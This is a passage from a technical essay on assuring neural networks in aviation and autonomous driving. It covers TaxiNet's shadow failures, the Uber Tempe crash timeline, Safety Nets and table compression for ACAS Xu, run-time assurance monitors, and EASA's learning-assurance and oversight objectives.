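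Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to search for cases where TaxiNet failed to keep an aircraft near the runway centreline. Despite the title, this was testing rather than proof. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and heading, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the run. The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

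Fremont and colleagues then looked for the causes. Early in the morning, the light was too dim. The aircraft veered off about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. Results were also poor on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When they repeated failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, the controller met the requirement every time, which showed that the network had caused all of these failures.

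A shadow on the runway doesn't change the correct steering, so this case fits the definition of an abrupt output change if the network's estimates with and without the shadow differed greatly. But the two scenes differ greatly in their pixels, so a proof of stability under small pixel changes would not have covered the shadow. Fremont and colleagues measured how far each run strayed from the centreline, not how the estimate changed between images, so their measurements don't show whether it jumped or drifted as the shadow moved.

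Retraining on more varied images raised the share of successful runs to 82%. Spreading those images more evenly over the possible conditions raised it to 83% and reduced runway departures to 0.6%. With extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway, 86% of runs succeeded, but the network did worse on the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead trained the 82% network further with intersection images added, its success rate fell to 73%. When engineers added TCAS's missing rule for reversing instructions, they could see from the code which other cases it affected. Retraining a network, however, can change its answer to any input, so engineers have to repeat all the tests after every repair.

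The failure rates do not predict how TaxiNet would perform at an airport, because the runs included starting angles of up to 30 degrees and gave rare conditions as much weight as common ones. Boeing never meant this prototype for service. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) traced some runway departures in the same task to the camera's position. The camera is on the right wing, so it sees different scenes from two positions equally far to the left and right of the centreline. In *SAVER* (2024), the aircraft started 5 metres off the line and the images contained random noise. The system had less than a 90% chance of bringing the aircraft within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing.

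### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software recorded. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

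| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
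| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Explicit design rules determined what it did after each change of class. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated her as a new object. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

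By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had walked from the middle of the left-turn lanes into the lane next to the car's. Her past positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software kept deleting them. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact might still have been early enough. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 157 feet from the point of impact, and if it had started braking at once, it could have stopped in about 137 feet within the software's own braking limits.

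Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks. As with the Airbus at Warsaw, a reviewer reading the written logic could have found the situation it left out.

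When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule made it withhold braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because the system raised false alarms, and Uber expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. After that second, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, not if it would only soften it. It planned a gradual slowdown instead, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The car had been about 73 feet away when the software recognised the danger. If it had braked at once, up to the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared and with the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour.

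Uber later changed all these rules. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version also contained other changes, so the test doesn't show how much the new rules contributed.

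The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. The record gives only partial evidence that small changes in input caused abrupt changes in output. The software changed its classification several times in 1.1 seconds while a person walked across the road in plain view. But the car covered about 70 feet in that time, so the sensor data were not nearly identical. The first change also came when the software switched from radar to lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The investigators published the classes but not the scores behind them, and they did not say whether a deep network produced the classes. Near-ties between scores, scores that change steeply with the input, and rules for choosing between sensors could each explain the changes. The harm, however, clearly depended on written rules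 that made the software disregard the person's earlier positions whenever the class changed.

### Learned braking and images from a stand-in camera

Uber's software at least recorded an object's class and predicted path, which investigators could read. A single network that turns images directly into driving commands, like Tesla's, doesn't have to produce either, so investigators might be unable to reconstruct a similar record after a crash.

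*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) studies a simulated emergency-braking system with two neural networks. The first uses images from a front-facing camera to estimate the distance to whatever is ahead. The second uses that estimate and the car's true speed to issue a braking command 20 times a second. A closed-loop proof for such a system requires a description of which images the camera could produce at each distance, but *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that no equations describe this.

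Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model of it. Some calculate the possible images from geometry, which works well for runways and marked lanes but poorly in less orderly surroundings. Others train another network to generate the images. In a 2025 study of emergency braking, researchers divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells, much as in the proofs for HorizontalCAS. They then checked each cell, accounting for every image the generator could produce.

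A proof of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce. In a 2022 taxiing study, the generator used only two numbers to represent all differences in appearance at a given position. If it never produced a shadow like the one that confused TaxiNet, the proof would not cover that shadow.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* tests its generator by giving the perception network both generated images and images left out of the generator's training data, and comparing the medians and middle halves of the resulting distance estimates. This is a reasonable check for typical images, but the images that lead to a crash may be rare ones whose estimates fall outside the middle half. The braking task is also simpler than the one in Tempe, because the network only has to estimate an object's distance, not decide whether it is a vehicle, a bicycle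 or a person about to cross.

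## Designs that limit what the network can do

Because tests and proofs miss some of a network's errors, engineers can also design the rest of the system so that a wrong output causes no harm, or use a network only during development and install simpler logic in the aircraft. These options depend largely on whether engineers have something to compare the network with. They can compare a collision-avoidance network with the lookup table, but for a network that processes camera images they have only labelled examples.

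### A network with a list of corrections

A Safety Net is a network combined with a stored list of the cases it gets wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for ACAS Xu's turning advisories. Before flight, engineers compare the network with the lookup table and store the table's entries wherever the two disagree. In flight, the software uses the stored entry if there is one for the encounter, and otherwise runs the network.

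The table has entries only at its grid points, but real encounters fall between them. Damour and colleagues therefore divided the space of encounters into boxes with grid points at the corners. They fixed the speeds of both aircraft and assumed that vertical separation was already lost, which left three inputs (distance, bearing and heading) and 304,000 boxes. Verifiers then checked whether every advisory the network can give within a box is one that the table gives for at least one of its eight corners. For example, if all eight corners have "strong left", the network must advise a strong left turn throughout the box, but if some have "weak left" instead, it may advise either.

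The two chosen network designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of states, and the corrections took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. A fast verifier checked the boxes in about 15 minutes, but exact verifiers needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it could not settle. Letting both speeds vary would produce 121 times as many boxes, which would take eight to ten months to check at the same rate.

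When a box passes, the result holds for every input inside it, but the test can locate a switch between advisories only to within a box. It can even miss an error at a grid point. If the table advises left, right and left at three neighbouring points in a row, both gaps between them allow either advisory, so a network that always advises left would pass despite being wrong at the middle point.

In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) dropped the boxes and stored only the grid points where the networks fail. In the August 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen and colleagues built complete Safety Nets of this kind for the simplified systems HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored every mismatch, so the combined system agrees with the lookup table at all grid points. Sizes in the table are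 in MiB (about 1.05 million bytes).

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 | 221.4 |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per grid point | 2.1 | 34.8 |

With this design, a poor network increases memory use but doesn't make the system less correct, because the list corrects every error. The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, but they compare their results with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X needs, and these simplified systems have much smaller tables. As the last row shows, a plain list of the correct advisories would use less memory than either Safety Net.

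Part of the reason is a bulky storage format, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a better one would shrink the VerticalCAS version to about 20 MiB. They expect a Safety Net for the full system to be considerably larger, since each ACAS Xu network would have to cover about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792. Their study demonstrates a way to guarantee that a network agrees with a table, but it does not establish how much memory the method would save in a real aircraft.

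The networks were also trained to pick the best advisory rather than reproduce all the scores. This made them more accurate, but the working system needs the scores to allow for sensor errors and to combine the results for several intruding aircraft.

A related design, described in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), adds a layer that corrects the network's output to satisfy stated constraints. The layer guarantees that all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy the relevant properties among the ten from Reluplex. It needs no table, but it prevents only violations of constraints that someone has specified. It would also enforce a mistaken requirement, such as property 2, which there was good reason to violate.

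### Rounding the inputs

In the 2026 Safety Nets, the software moves each encounter to the nearest grid point before it consults the list or the network. Jia and Rinard proposed this rounding as a safety measure in its own right in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). Rounding leaves the network with a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them.

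Two networks were trained on a modified version of HorizontalCAS with five inputs. The grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes 860,672 combinations. Running the larger network on every combination took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. Those outputs are enough to check any number of properties, whereas a conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check one. In operation, the rounding step slowed the network by about 2%.

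The drawback is that every change of advisory now happens at the edge of a grid cell. The two largest distances in the HorizontalCAS grid are 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so the network receives 48,000 for an intruder at 51,999 feet and 56,000 for one at 52,001 feet. A two-foot difference in distance becomes an 8,000-foot difference in the network's input. As with the table, a computer can at least list the edges where the advisory changes.

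Rounding also removes the smooth interpolation that let the early networks turn slightly sooner than the table in simulation. A finer grid would restore some of that interpolation. Halving the spacing of all five inputs would multiply the number of combinations by about 32, and the check would still take less than half a minute. The method is impractical for images because there are too many possible images to check.

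A complete check of individual advisories does not make a system safe. Bak and Tran applied rounding to whole encounters and found collisions. Jia and Rinard's larger network also differed from its table at 1.46% of grid points. The check finds such errors, but engineers then have to retrain the network or add a list of corrections.

### A simpler system that takes over

Engineers can leave the network uncorrected and install a second, simpler system that takes control when the network leads the aircraft into danger. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes this pattern, called run-time assurance. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it wrote the document mainly for unmanned aircraft. The network, or any other software too complicated for normal certification, is the "complex function". Four other parts surround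 it:

- an input manager, which supplies data to the other parts
- a safety monitor, which watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both
- a switch, which disconnects the complex function when the monitor detects danger
- a recovery function, which then brings the aircraft to safety

These four parts must meet the assurance level required by the safety assessment, but the network does not need the usual development evidence. Developers can also retrain the network after certification with few other changes. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of Collins Aerospace slides on the same approach, acknowledges that the learned component "may still contain surprises". The approach relies on the architecture to keep them from affecting safety.

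A monitor works only if it acts early enough. Suppose the monitor takes 2 seconds to confirm a danger, the aircraft takes 1 second to respond, and a recovery turn takes 20 seconds to produce a safe distance. The monitor must then detect the danger at least 23 seconds before closest approach. If the two aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second, they are still 23,000 feet apart then. A monitor that looks only 15 seconds ahead would raise a correct alarm too late.

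The switch is itself an abrupt output change. Just before the threshold, the network may be advising a weak left turn, and just after it, the recovery function may order a strong right. The aircraft may already be turning when the recovery starts, so engineers can't assume straight flight and have to work out the set of states from which the recovery function succeeds. The monitor must switch as soon as any advisory from the network could take the aircraft outside that set before the next check. A proof that the monitor does this would hold for every network, because it makes no assumption about the network's outputs.

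Control may also pass back and forth, because a network that regains control once the danger seems over may steer towards the intruder again and trigger another switch. Using different thresholds for taking and returning control reduces this, as in a thermostat. The switch is still easier to examine than the boundaries inside a network, because people chose its conditions and wrote them down.

F3269 uses an automatic ground-avoidance system as an example, and the pattern suits that task well because the ground does not move and climbing away from it is usually right. Avoiding an intruder is harder because it moves and a turn to either side may be wrong, so the recovery function would need competent collision-avoidance logic of its own. A 23-second threshold is also close to the point at which TCAS can issue an instruction, so the network would decide only the early, gentle turns. It might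 still reduce the number of alerts, but preventing collisions would depend mostly on the conventional logic.

Monitors also fail if they share the network's weaknesses. If a faulty sensor reports the intruder in the wrong place, a monitor that uses the same sensor will approve a wrong turn.

### Flagging single doubtful outputs

Some monitors check the network's answer rather than the aircraft's situation. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes one for image classifiers. For each picture, the monitor makes 1,000 copies with small random changes and counts how many the network assigns to the same class as the original. If the count exceeds a threshold, the monitor accepts the answer. Otherwise it flags the picture for a human expert. The method resembles randomised smoothing, but it rejects unstable answers instead of replacing them with a majority vote.

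The researchers set the threshold and the size of the random changes separately for each class, using ordinary and adversarial pictures. They tested DEM on two networks that classify small colour photographs. Depending on the class and the network, it caught 86 to 99% of adversarial pictures but accepted only 50 to 99% of genuine ones. For cats, it flagged about half of the pictures that the network had classified correctly. The check is fast, taking less than 0.003 seconds per picture.

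Katz, Levy and colleagues write that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace standards, but they consider the best classes good enough. That second judgment is hard to accept for critical functions. Catching 99% of errors makes undetected errors a hundred times rarer, which is far from enough if they need to be a million times rarer. Each class also had at most 547 adversarial test pictures, far too few to support a claim about very rare failures.

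The test left out pictures that the network misclassified without any attack. DEM checks for unstable answers, so it can miss an ordinary mistake that is stable. If a runway network misjudges its position because of a large shadow, it may make the same mistake on all 1,000 copies.

In collision avoidance, the method would flag encounters near every decision boundary, including the necessary ones. No expert could review those cases in the seconds available, so the system would again need a fallback that can choose a turn.

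### Installing logic without a network

Engineers can also use learning or optimisation to find good decisions, then install ordinary code that reproduces them. Decision trees are the obvious form for this code, but those that Julian and colleagues tested in 2018 copied the ACAS Xu table less accurately than a network did, and a 100-megabyte tree is too large for anyone to read.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compressed the tables exactly with a close relative of the tree. A binary decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no tests in which identical branches are stored only once. Here, each test checks one of the 30 binary digits that identify a grid point. Large regions of the table have the same advisory, so many branches are identical. The order of the tests also affects the diagram's size. For one table, a better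 order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

Each of the five tables, one for each previous advisory, shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. The five diagrams together need about 12 megabytes, below the 120-megabyte target that Julian and colleagues had set for existing equipment. Boniol and colleagues compared the resulting code with the table entries and found no differences. On small embedded computers, a decision took 3 to 7 microseconds on average.

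They also compared five of the early ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the tables advise "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where they advise a turn. Average accuracy can therefore hide errors where they matter most. However, these tables have about 449 million states, while the networks were trained on a table with 120 million, so some of the disagreement may come from changes to the table.

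The diagrams can also be used to check the table itself. In some states, the table violates property 5, which requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the properties should then count as correct. A Safety Net would reproduce the table's advisory in these states even if that advisory is wrong.

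The method's one serious limitation is that the diagrams store only the best advisory, so they can handle one intruder but cannot combine scores for several. Storing the scores would make the diagrams much larger. The installed logic is also hard to read because it is about 1.5 million lines of C code. People can't review that line by line, but a computer can check exactly whether the code satisfies a property and return a specific encounter whenever it doesn't.

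AI models can now write both code and proofs about it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that people can rely on these proofs, even though the models make mistakes, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. The model then has to try again. People need to trust the checker and understand the statement it has confirmed, but they don't need to trust the model.

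Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem, published in October, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

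These properties do little to ensure that a program gives the right answer. For example, a proof that a network's code never misuses memory could hold for any set of weights.

For ACAS Xu, a more useful proof would show that the code matches the table, or that it keeps the aircraft a minimum distance apart under stated assumptions about how they fly. With AI, both kinds of proof could take much less work, but neither proof can correct a bad requirement like the one in the Warsaw accident.

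### Collision avoidance compared with vision

For collision avoidance with a single intruder, exact compression of the table is the strongest of these designs. It saves enough memory to remove the original reason for using a network, and it introduces no new errors. If the system needs scores for several intruders, a network with rounded inputs is a reasonable alternative, provided engineers check its scores as well as its advisories. A list of corrections can then fix its outputs in the states where it fails. With either design, engineers still have to examine whole encounters, because matching the table doesn't show that the table keeps aircraft apart.

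None of this applies to vision systems, because they have no table to compress and there are too many possible camera images to list. They therefore depend on monitors and fallbacks, and work best where a simple safe action exists, such as stopping on a taxiway or abandoning a landing while the aircraft is still high enough.

The monitor should use information that does not come from the same image. For example, the Airbus landing system's position estimate can jump when a different candidate runway gets the highest score. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second moves 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so a few lines of ordinary code can reject an estimate that moves 1,000 metres in that time. The same check would miss an error that grows slowly, as might happen when a shadow moves across the runway. Catching that error would take another source, such as satellite navigation.

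Checks on the image itself are weaker. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) examines methods for detecting images unlike the training data, mainly using the example of a runway camera. Simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar images similar scores. It can also be unclear which images should count as unfamiliar. If the training images show one airport by day and night but another only by day, a night image of the second airport combines a familiar place and familiar lighting in a new way.

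Machine-checked proofs are still useful in such a system for verifying the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which are small programs whose required behavior engineers can specify exactly.

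## Human oversight: what is lost and what regulators ask for instead

Monitors and fallbacks limit the harm a network can do, but people still have to approve the system, supervise it and fix it after an accident. With human-written logic, an author chooses each rule, a reviewer traces the code to requirements, an operator supervises the system in use, and an investigator finds and repairs faults. Replacing that logic with a network changes all four roles.

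The most detailed proposals for replacing the lost oversight come from Europe. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which lists objectives for developers to work towards until binding rules exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA already applies these objectives to individual projects through special conditions.

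### The author chooses examples instead of rules

Whoever set the 25-second threshold in TCAS could explain why it is not 20 or 30 seconds. Nobody chose the boundaries in an ACAS Xu network individually. People chose the training examples, the network's size and the error measure, and each choice affects all the boundaries at once. When Julian and colleagues penalised certain errors more heavily, they deliberately changed many of their network's advisories, but they did not decide which encounters would be affected.

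EASA therefore requires developers to define the operational design domain and show that their data sets cover it completely and represent it fairly. At an industry panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said that data for real flights have to represent the weather, the lighting, the geometry and everything else that defines the aircraft's surroundings. The task is much easier for ACAS Xu, because its domain is a range for each of seven inputs and the table covers it with a regular grid.

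According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, EASA calls the declared operating domain a "proxy" for traceability. It is a weak proxy because a trace to a requirement gives the reason for an output, whereas the domain shows only that the system should have been able to handle the input. All the collisions that Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu prototypes began inside the operating range.

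### The reviewer can no longer trace the parts

DO-178C requires tracing in both directions between requirements and code. Tracing code back to requirements protects better against unintended behavior, because it exposes code that serves no requirement. Collins Aerospace (2023) calls these traceability objectives "irrelevant" for a neural network. A reviewer can still trace the network as a whole to a requirement such as "reproduce the table's advisories". But if the network also does something that nobody asked for, the reviewer can't discover it by looking for a separate part that serves no requirement.

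Traceability matters most for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, because no feasible test can show that such failures are rare enough. Some engineers think traceability matters little. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace told the panel that his company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, not by how engineers implemented it. That is reasonable for the Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude, because its failures have minor effects and testing can show that they are rare enough.

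### Nobody reads 120 million table entries either

Reviewers never read the ACAS X table, and no single person reads all the code in a modern aircraft. But a network is hard to review even when it is short enough to read. The 13,000 weights and biases of an ACAS Xu prototype would fill about 30 pages at a few hundred numbers per page. A reviewer could read them in a day and learn almost nothing about when the aircraft will turn.

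Reviewers can read a large program in pieces. At 100 lines an hour, a million lines would take one person 10,000 hours, or about six working years, but a team can divide the work because each reader can judge a module against its own requirements. Reviewers cannot divide a network this way because no group of weights has its own requirements. They could not divide a sufficiently tangled program either.

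Reviewers can check the table without reading it by having an independent team write its own program for the optimisation, run it on the same model and penalties, and compare all 600 million scores. Any difference beyond rounding means that one of the programs is wrong. However, two teams that train networks on the same data will normally get different weights, and often different advisories near the boundaries, even if neither has made a mistake. A difference between their networks shows where the data did not determine the answer, but not which network is right.

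### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA asks for learning assurance in place of tracing code. In the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, this means all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, with enough generalisation and robustness.

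Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and climbs back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for learning, and together they form a W:

1. Write the network's requirements and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect, label and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the network and verify the result. This completes the first V.
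4. Convert the trained network into a program for the aircraft's computer.
5. Verify that program, first by itself and then as part of the system. This completes the second V.

The second round of verification is necessary because converting the network can change its decisions. Suppose two advisories have scores of 0.104 and 0.096, and the aircraft's computer keeps only two decimal places. Both scores become 0.10, and the advisory then depends on which one the program compares first. EASA allows such optimisations during conversion only if they leave the network's behaviour unchanged within stated tolerances. This conversion would meet a tolerance of 0.005 on each score, so developers would also need a criterion for the advisories themselves.

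Learning assurance gives the reviewer the data, the training records and the test results to examine, but it does not make any single decision easier to explain. This review can reveal a mistake in the data, such as a missing kind of weather, but not an unwanted decision boundary between two correct examples, unless a test happens to cover it.

### What EASA asks about similar inputs

Several objectives in the 2024 concept paper deal directly with small changes of input. The codes are EASA's own.

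| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse how far the result of training depends on changes in the data, labelling errors and random starting weights |
| LM-12 | Verify that the trained network is stable when its inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise, over the whole operational design domain |
| LM-13 | Verify that it is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog, and against unfamiliar and adversarial inputs |
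| LM-14 | Check the predicted generalisation bounds against the test data |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification is complete, including coverage of the whole domain for stability |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Repeat the stability and robustness checks on the program that will run in service |

EASA's "stability" in LM-12 is close to what researchers call local robustness. The objective is demanding because it applies to the whole domain and explicitly includes singular points and corner cases. But it doesn't specify how large an input fluctuation the model must tolerate or how much the output may change, so the developer has to propose both limits and persuade EASA to accept them.

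A criterion cannot require the advisory to stay the same under small input changes everywhere, because every useful network has decision boundaries. A workable criterion for collision avoidance would allow the advisory to change wherever both the old and new advisories are safe. Determining where they are safe requires a separate analysis of how the aircraft move, like the one for VerticalCAS.

EASA expects developers to show stability through "verification cases", but without a limit on how steeply the network's output can change, each test case covers only a single point. For performance, the concept paper asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters in the domain, which takes far fewer tests than covering all combinations. For example, if each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network is divided into ten ranges, about 120 well-chosen tests can include every pair of ranges from different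 inputs, whereas covering all combinations takes 100,000. If a fault appears only when three inputs each fall in a particular range, those inputs have 1,000 possible combinations of ranges, and 120 tests cover at most 120 of them.

Mathematical proof could close this gap. In 2024, EASA considered formal methods promising for LM-13 but described them as apparently limited to local evaluations. That description is fair for image networks but was already too pessimistic for small controllers. Julian and Kochenderfer covered every encounter in their simplified systems in 2019, though only under narrow assumptions about how the aircraft fly.

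LM-11 could help find unwanted boundaries. A developer could train the same network ten times from different random starting weights and map the encounters where the ten disagree, because the advisory in those encounters depends on the random starting weights. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because separately trained networks often share mistakes. For example, an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another.

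### The operator gets an explanation, if there is time for one

An operator who knows a rule can predict what the system will do and notice when it breaks the rule. Pilots, for example, can learn roughly when TCAS will give an instruction. With a network, they have to generalise from experience. If the network's output can change abruptly, a long series of sensible advisories is weak evidence that it will give a sensible one in a slightly different encounter.

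EASA asks for explainability, which it defines as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes development explainability, for engineers, certifiers and investigators, from operational explainability, for pilots and air traffic controllers. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and the extraction of rules from a trained network. Where nobody can fully understand the network's logic, EASA expects extra safety measures.

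Neither heatmaps nor extracted rules seem likely to help much with collision avoidance. The network takes only a handful of numbers as input, so a heatmap would show the pilot little more than that the intruder's distance and bearing matter. Extracted rules have to be short to be readable, but even decision trees far too large to read copied the ACAS Xu table poorly. A short list would probably misdescribe the network even more often, most likely near the decision boundaries, where an engineer would want to consult it.

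A pilot who has to respond within about five seconds also has no time to study an explanation, and rejecting a correct instruction is dangerous, as the Überlingen collision showed. A pilot's power to override a collision-avoidance network is therefore a poor safeguard against its errors. Operational explanations suit slower decisions better, such as whether to accept a recommended cruising altitude.

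EASA also classifies AI systems by how much the operator can do. Its 2024 concept paper dealt with two levels and left a third for later. EASA (2026), in a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, lists these three levels and a Level 0 below them.

| Level | Role of the human |
|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Does not interact with the AI, which has no link to decisions |
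| 1: assistance | Takes the decisions, with the AI supplying information or suggestions |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Oversees an AI that decides or acts automatically |
| 3: advanced automation | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E. The same ACAS Xu network, with the same errors, could fall under several of these oversight levels. If it only showed its advisory to a remote pilot, it would probably count as Level 1. If the autopilot carried out the turn while the pilot watched, it would be Level 2. If the radio link failed and nobody could intervene, it would be Level 3.

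EASA warns in the same paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a human operator. EASA asks for the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover.

### The investigator can reproduce a fault but not simply edit it

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. Without a record of what happened, neither the driver nor a safety representative could tell whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure.

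EASA asks for data recording to prevent this situation in aviation. The recordings are for monitoring the system in use, reassessing its safety and investigating accidents. With the exact inputs, an investigator can run the network again, get the same wrong output and then vary one condition at a time. Fremont and colleagues found the effect of the aircraft's shadow on TaxiNet in much this way. So an investigator can often connect a network's fault to a condition in the world, though not to a faulty line of code.

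A deep network is harder to repair than written code. Suppose a system receives one input x between 0 and 1 and turns right if x is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and left otherwise. After an incident, investigators conclude that it should also turn right at x = 0.25. If the rule is written in code, an engineer can change the first threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, and anyone reading the code can see that only inputs between 0.2 and 0.3 get a different decision.

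A small network can make the same original decisions by turning right whenever this score is positive:

g(x) = 0.2 − x + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 0.25 the score is −0.05, so the network turns left. Training can adjust the constant 0.2, the weight −1 on x and the weight 2 on the ReLU node. The usual procedure changes each one in proportion to its influence on the score at the faulty input. The influence is 1 for the constant, 0.25 for the weight on x and 0 for the weight on the ReLU node, because that node is off at x = 0.25. A step of size 0.08 raises the constant to 0.28 and the weight on x to −0.98. The score at x = 0.25 is now 0.035, so the network turns right as intended.

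| | Original | Edited threshold | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right below | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.286 |
| Turns right above | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.706 |

The second boundary has moved further than the one that needed repair, because both depend on the same constant. Inputs between 0.706 and 0.8 now produce a right turn, though no one had reported a problem with them. Old test cases may not reveal this. For example, the retrained network would still pass tests at x = 0.7, where left is correct, and x = 0.9, where right is correct.

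In practice, developers retrain on the old examples together with the new one, which tends to keep the other boundaries from moving where examples lie close to them. The boundaries can still move between examples, and a real network has thousands of shared weights instead of one shared constant. TaxiNet, for example, did worse overall after further training meant to fix its weakness at one intersection.

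Editing code has side effects too. Several parts of a program may use the same threshold, and an edit that makes the aircraft turn earlier also changes its positions later in the encounter. Engineers can at least search the program for every use of the threshold, but with a network they have to compare the old and new versions over the whole input space. That is feasible for a small controller with rounded inputs, like Jia and Rinard's, but not for a network that takes camera images. A stored list of corrections, as in a Safety Net, avoids the problem because adding an entry changes nothing else.

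For changes, EASA asks mainly for good records. Developers have to keep versions of the data sets and tools, control changes, record problems and be able to reproduce what they did. If they alter the computer or software environment in which the network runs, they must also analyse which objectives they have to meet again. These records let an authority establish which network was flying and how its developers made it, but they do not limit the effects of retraining. At the 2025 panel, Durand said regulators and industry still had to work out how to update trained models safely without certifying them again from the beginning.

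### Where the European rules stand

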